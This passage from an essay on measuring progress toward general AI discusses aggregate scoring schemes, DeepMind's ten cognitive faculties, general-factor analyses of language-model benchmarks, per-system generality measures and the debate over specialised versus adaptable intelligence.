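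The 24% figure depends heavily on how GPT-5's zero for memory storage is scored. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of the human level. If we replace GPT-5's zero with 1%, its geometric mean rises from 16% to 39% and its overall score from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory could distinguish one millionth of human ability from 1%. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its score on his measure would more than double, to about 55%. The measure is therefore very sensitive to how we score the worst domain, which is often the one we know least about.

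Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18%. But percentages on two different tests don't share a scale, and the match didn't last. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 later rose above 90%, which few people would take to mean that a model is 90% of a general AI.

A harder problem for any measure of this kind is that some people lack an entire domain of ability. Someone with no sight and full marks in the other nine domains would have an ordinary average of 90% but would score about 38% on Fourati's measure. Nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. Fourati could reasonably reply that only essential abilities should count and that sight isn't essential, but someone would then have to decide which abilities are essential before applying any formula. Memory may be a better candidate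 than sight. Publishing all ten scores seems better than either kind of total because it lets readers make this decision themselves.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues do without a total. Their framework, published in March 2026, has ten faculties, eight of which they regard as building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
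- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

Two of the ten abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that is very weak in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

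The test protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has practised on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a model may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer.

Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Such a sample is a much better baseline than the small or selective ones used for Ying and colleagues' games and ARC-AGI-3.

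In the last stage, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages form its cognitive profile. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each.

Few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the share, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 (assuming scores follow a bell curve), it would be only one person in 11. Grace's point about the phrase "human-level" applies here too, since a machine that is at least average at everything is more capable overall than an average person.

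Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for three invented systems, so we have not yet learned anything about a real one from their framework. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to create private ones. Until those tests exist, nobody can complete a profile, and models may well be weakest in the faculties that lack tests.

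Burnell and colleagues don't include speed among their faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it alongside them. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their total score. Without it, GPT-5 gets 54 points out of 90, or 60%.

The two groups also disagree about how to treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where one strength makes up for a missing ability, as when a model searches the web because it can't recall a fact reliably. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. But they acknowledge that if a model may search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the model remembers. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

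### Whether human categories suit machines

Both groups assume that categories from the study of human minds are a good guide to what a general machine needs. People are the only example of general intelligence we have, so they are a natural place to start. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that because psychological theory had settled the domains beforehand, a company can't quietly drop the ones its model fails. But the paper notes that the definition tests coverage of the domains, not transfer to unfamiliar conditions. It also separates the theory, which has independent support, from the choices researchers made when applying it to AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

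Those choices have large effects. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept long-term memory as one domain, with storage and retrieval counting equally within it, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory to rate how general AI systems are, but puts the abilities into two groups that each count for half. One group covers the senses and movement, so a system with no score there can't exceed 50%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses a similar division and justifies it by the importance of the body in human thought. Both papers measure memory and speed separately from generality, so a language model with no long-term memory would lose no generality points for that, though it could lose up to half of them for having no body.

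DeepMind's list treats attention and metacognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives neither its own domain. Mathematics makes up a tenth of that definition, but DeepMind treats it as only one area in which a system might reason or solve problems. A theory of human abilities therefore narrows the choice of categories but doesn't fully determine it.

A more basic difficulty is that psychologists found the abilities by looking for test scores that vary together from person to person, and this method can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If every adult knows that a cup hidden behind a book is still there, a question about the cup reveals no differences between people, so a test designer has no reason to include it. Machines may fail at such things. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by adding questions that would be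 trivial for most adults, such as what happens to a dropped bottle. But the theory gives no basis for choosing these questions, so they have to rely on their own sense of what is hard for machines.

The same score may also mean different things for a person and a machine. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same correct answers can fit several descriptions of what a model can do. A model that passes a law test may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a text it is given, or only at recognising familiar kinds of question. Each description fits the test answers, but each leads to a different prediction about what the model will do in a lawyer's office. We know from long experience roughly how far a person's test result extends. For a machine, we need new evidence both that the test shows an ability and that the ability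 carries over to work, and we also have to check that the ability shown by the test is the one the work requires. Reynolds mentions companies that advertised legal research tools as free of invented facts because of how they had built them. Researchers who tested the tools found invented facts in more than 17% of queries.

Memory is probably where the human categories fit worst. People have a working memory that holds a few items for seconds and a long-term memory that lasts for years, so a psychologist can test the two separately. A language model can take in the text of several books at once through its context window, and software can save that text for later. The context window holds far more than human working memory, but storing text this way doesn't change the model's weights, whereas storing a memory changes a person's brain. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as working memory used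 as a substitute for the long-term memory the model lacks, and argue that it becomes expensive and fails as material accumulates over weeks. Burnell and colleagues think the division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines, and would test only how much a system retains, how accurately and for how long. The second approach seems better for measuring progress. If relying on saved text does fail after a few weeks, a test that lasts that long will show it. If it doesn't fail, the machine has the ability but achieves it differently from people, much as Deep Blue played good chess by a different method.

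Machines also have abilities that don't fit on a human list. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly. They also note that language models take in text without seeing it, which makes reading easier in some ways but has made spelling surprisingly hard. They expect to revise their categories as systems develop, and say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance at real work. One could test this on existing models, for example by measuring their planning and checking whether those that score badly also fail at long projects.

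## Whether there is one general ability to measure

We could learn nearly as much from a single test as from DeepMind's ten if models that were bad at planning were also bad at arithmetic, reading and everything else. Inferring progress toward general AI from one task relies on a similar assumption. Success at one task predicts success at others only to the extent that abilities rise together, and Deep Blue's strength at chess predicted nothing about what else it could do. For over a century, psychologists have studied how strongly abilities correlate in people, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

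### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

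Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations. Here are some invented correlations for four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Recalling digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Recalling digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |
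| Loading on the general factor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor accounts for everything the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Vocabulary, with a loading of 0.8, and arithmetic, with a loading of 0.7, therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. We can also calculate loadings from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and rotation, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading. Using digit recall in place of rotation gives 0.64 again. Real data never agree this exactly, so software finds the loadings that best fit the correlations, and adds more factors if one fits badly.

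The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor explains. The average share is 44% here and usually 40 to 50% in people. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their total variance. It gives 57% for the same table because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable.

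A general factor doesn't prove that a single general ability causes the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without one. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. Another explanation, called mutualism, is that growth in one ability leads to growth in others. For example, reading improves vocabulary, and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

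A general factor also doesn't imply a high level of ability. Researchers have found one in dogs and orangutans. In earlier work, Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold among AI systems, not to a human level of ability. A collection of very weak models could meet that definition, so the definition wouldn't help anyone judge how much progress remains.

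### What one factor explains in language models

The final version of Ilić and Gignac's paper, from 2024, covers 591 language models and 12 tests, including school mathematics, history and medical knowledge. The correlations between test scores were all positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, considerably more than in people.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, but that structure produced impossible results (negative variances), and a single factor alone fitted the data badly. They settled on a general factor, a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, it needs to be confirmed on other language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors instead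 of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Epoch AI assumes a single dimension in order to compare models that have taken different tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the statistical model places each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

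*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))*

Here *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose *s* is 0.1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If enough models take both, Epoch can estimate how far apart their difficulties are, and then compare an old model that took only the first with a new one that took only the second.

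The index assumes one general ability, so it can't show that one exists. The evidence is how well a single number reproduces the separate scores. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, reports a good match. In a principal component analysis of the index's benchmarks created from 2023 onwards, the first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is where "Claudiness" comes from. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have affected the result.

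A later Epoch AI analysis of 15 benchmarks, with models up to Claude Opus 4.5, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that, of two models, the one that scores higher in mathematics also scores higher in coding about three times in four. For two tests in the same category, the figure is about four times in five. Among these models, success at one task is fairly good evidence about others.

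That still doesn't justify treating Deep Blue's victory as evidence of progress toward general AI, because the samples consist of systems that companies built to do many things. The correlations would have been much lower if the samples had included chess engines and programs that predict protein structures.

### Other explanations of the correlations

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason, because newer models do better on every benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested this on 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. It fitted a straight line of scores against release dates for each benchmark and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every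 correlation between benchmarks stayed positive. Release dates therefore explain part of the pattern but not most of it, at least on these five benchmarks.

Correlations can be much lower among models of similar age. In the Game Arena results from February 2026, the rankings of ten leading models at chess and poker had a correlation of only about 0.16. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to show higher correlations, because a 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model at almost everything. A general score is therefore less useful for choosing between this year's best models than the overall figures suggest.

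Krakauer also argues that the general component is weakening as companies specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. But each figure comes from only seven models, and his significance tests found no statistically significant second component.

His claim that abilities trade off against one another is weaker still. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone nearly guarantees this. If the five benchmarks have equal weight, removing the component means subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. If the five benchmarks are also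 equally variable, the remaining correlations average exactly −0.25, whether or not abilities trade off.

Model size explains only a small part of the correlation between tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at 0.54, with the steepest gains below about ten billion parameters. A test with the average loading of 0.81 on that factor would then correlate with size at about 0.44. Among models of equal size, the typical correlation between two tests would fall only from 0.73 to roughly 0.67. The effect of size also need not count against a general ability, because if bigger networks are better at everything, size may be one of the causes of that ability.

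Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train nearly all language models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more of this text will know more law, medicine and history, even if knowing one doesn't help with the others. This resembles Thomson's explanation, with facts and patterns in the text as the small skills. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has learned. They had too little information about training data to test the difference. Many of their models were also adaptations of the same few originals. They discarded 85% of the initial 3,862 models to reduce this problem, but they relied partly on the models' names, which don't always show that two models share an original.

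The tests may also be too similar. All 12 use text, and none measures vision, memory or speed. Models' scores on law and ethics correlated with their scores on health at 0.98, but both sets of questions come from the same multiple-choice collection. Long tests also raise correlations because they contain less chance error. On the six shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. Even that is higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 between the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, so neither problem seems to explain the whole difference from people. But the general dimension is weaker in broader sets of benchmarks. It accounted for 90% of the variation in Krakauer's five benchmarks and about half in the larger set in Epoch's component analysis.

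The remaining possibility is that models do well at many different tasks because companies work on each one. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and office tasks and Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics.

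The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at these tasks, while in the contingent world it should improve only where somebody has paid for the work. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the scores follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they can't see its training data.

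### Measuring generality in a single system

A general factor describes differences within a group, so it can't show how general any one system is. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it can't detect one that every person has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, but a group of models like these could still show one dominant factor.

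In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that applies to one system at a time. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) explains that it is based on a curve showing how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Capability is how far up the difficulty scale the system gets, and generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. A system is general if it does nearly everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it, and specialised if it succeeds at some very hard tasks but fails at some easy ones.

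As a simple example, suppose there are ten kinds of task, and in each kind a system succeeds up to a certain level of difficulty and fails above it. Capability is then the average of the ten levels, spread is their standard deviation, and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

| System | Highest level in the ten kinds of task | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 10 in one, 0 in nine | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
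| Even beginner | 1 in all ten | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Uneven generalist | 8 in five, 4 in five | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

The specialist and the beginner have the same capability and differ only in spread. We need both numbers because a system can be perfectly general and nearly useless, as the beginner's result shows. If every system in a group had a spread of zero, they would rank in the same order on every kind of task, which is the strongest possible positive manifold.

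The measure requires a common scale of difficulty, which is hard to construct. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa, as Moravec's paradox illustrates. If we rate tasks by how hard they are for people, a machine with uneven abilities will look specialised partly because its strengths differ from ours. If we rate them by the resources a solution requires, as the definition suggests, we have to specify what kind of machine is solving them.

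### Dropping intelligence and keeping generality

Dhar and colleagues argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality is the aim of building systems that do many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence. Realism is the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains success at those tasks. They think only generality is needed, because we can average a system's performance over many tasks without believing that anything inside it corresponds to intelligence.

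Part of their evidence is that models' scores on ARC-AGI don't track their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The mismatch counts against one of the two as a measure of general usefulness, but we can't tell which. It could be LMArena, since people may vote for answers because they are pleasant or well formatted.

The statistical argument for testing many tasks is that averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error of an estimate by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks would give a tenth of the error of one. This is a good reason to test widely, but it holds only if the tasks are a random sample of those we care about. Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that are easy to write and mark, so averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of performance on that kind of task rather than on the ones we care about. Somebody still has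 to decide which tasks count and how much, and that decision reopens much of the dispute about intelligence.

A realist could reply that the correlations between abilities are a reason to believe that intelligence exists. Dhar and colleagues answer that overlapping demands could produce the same correlations, so there is no need to posit an extra entity. Thomson's example supports this answer. But they also claim that intelligence adds nothing practical to evaluation, which seems too strong. If abilities share a common dimension, whatever its cause, a few tests can predict results on many others, and we don't have to test everything separately.

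They also seem unsure how to define generality. They first define it as average performance, then reject this because an average can't distinguish failing at trivial tasks from failing at the hardest ones. They therefore use spread instead, but the formula they print gives more able systems lower scores. If two systems succeed at everything up to a sharp limit, the one that stops at level 2 gets a generality of 1.22 and the one that stops at level 4 gets 0.43. The standard deviation in the example above avoids this problem because it is zero for both.

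### Aiming at adaptation instead

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose authors include Yann LeCun, rejects generality as a goal. It argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution shaped it for survival in the physical world. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer plays much better. On this view, we feel general because we can't perceive the tasks we are unable to learn.

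Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every possible environment. Hassabis considers brains general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. LeCun and his co-authors respond that people never have unlimited time or memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis is right that human abilities don't need to be universal to count as general. But his standard doesn't help much in measuring progress, because an ordinary laptop could also compute nearly anything with enough time, memory and the right program.

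The paper's second argument is that specialised systems outperform general ones. A system that divides its capacity among unrelated tasks may do worse at each, a problem known as negative transfer. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and it concludes that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry. Queen's lead over much larger general models at chess supports the argument. Mathematics is evidence against it, since the more general models of 2025 did better at the Olympiad than the specialised systems of 2024. Some large networks also send different questions to different groups of parameters. The paper counts this as specialisation, but a person who uses one such network for everything is still using a general system.

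The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to surpass people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would measure such a system by how quickly it learns. The paper acknowledges that this is close to Chollet's definition, but it rejects human performance as the standard. Most people would call such a system a general AI, so much of the disagreement is about terminology.

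Speed of adaptation is sensible to measure, but it doesn't avoid the difficulties the paper finds in other definitions. The paper objects that performance tests need an endless list of tasks, but measuring a learner's speed also requires someone to choose tasks. The paper limits these to useful tasks without defining "useful". A learner may also adapt quickly because of earlier practice, which Chollet's formula is meant to discount.

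It is also unclear whether adaptability is one ability. A system might learn games quickly and office procedures slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and reported that they struggled. At the time, the best models also did badly on ARC-AGI-3, but the leading models have since nearly mastered it. If the newest models now also learn Epoch's board game quickly, that would be some evidence for a general ability to adapt. If they still struggle, much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from something narrower.
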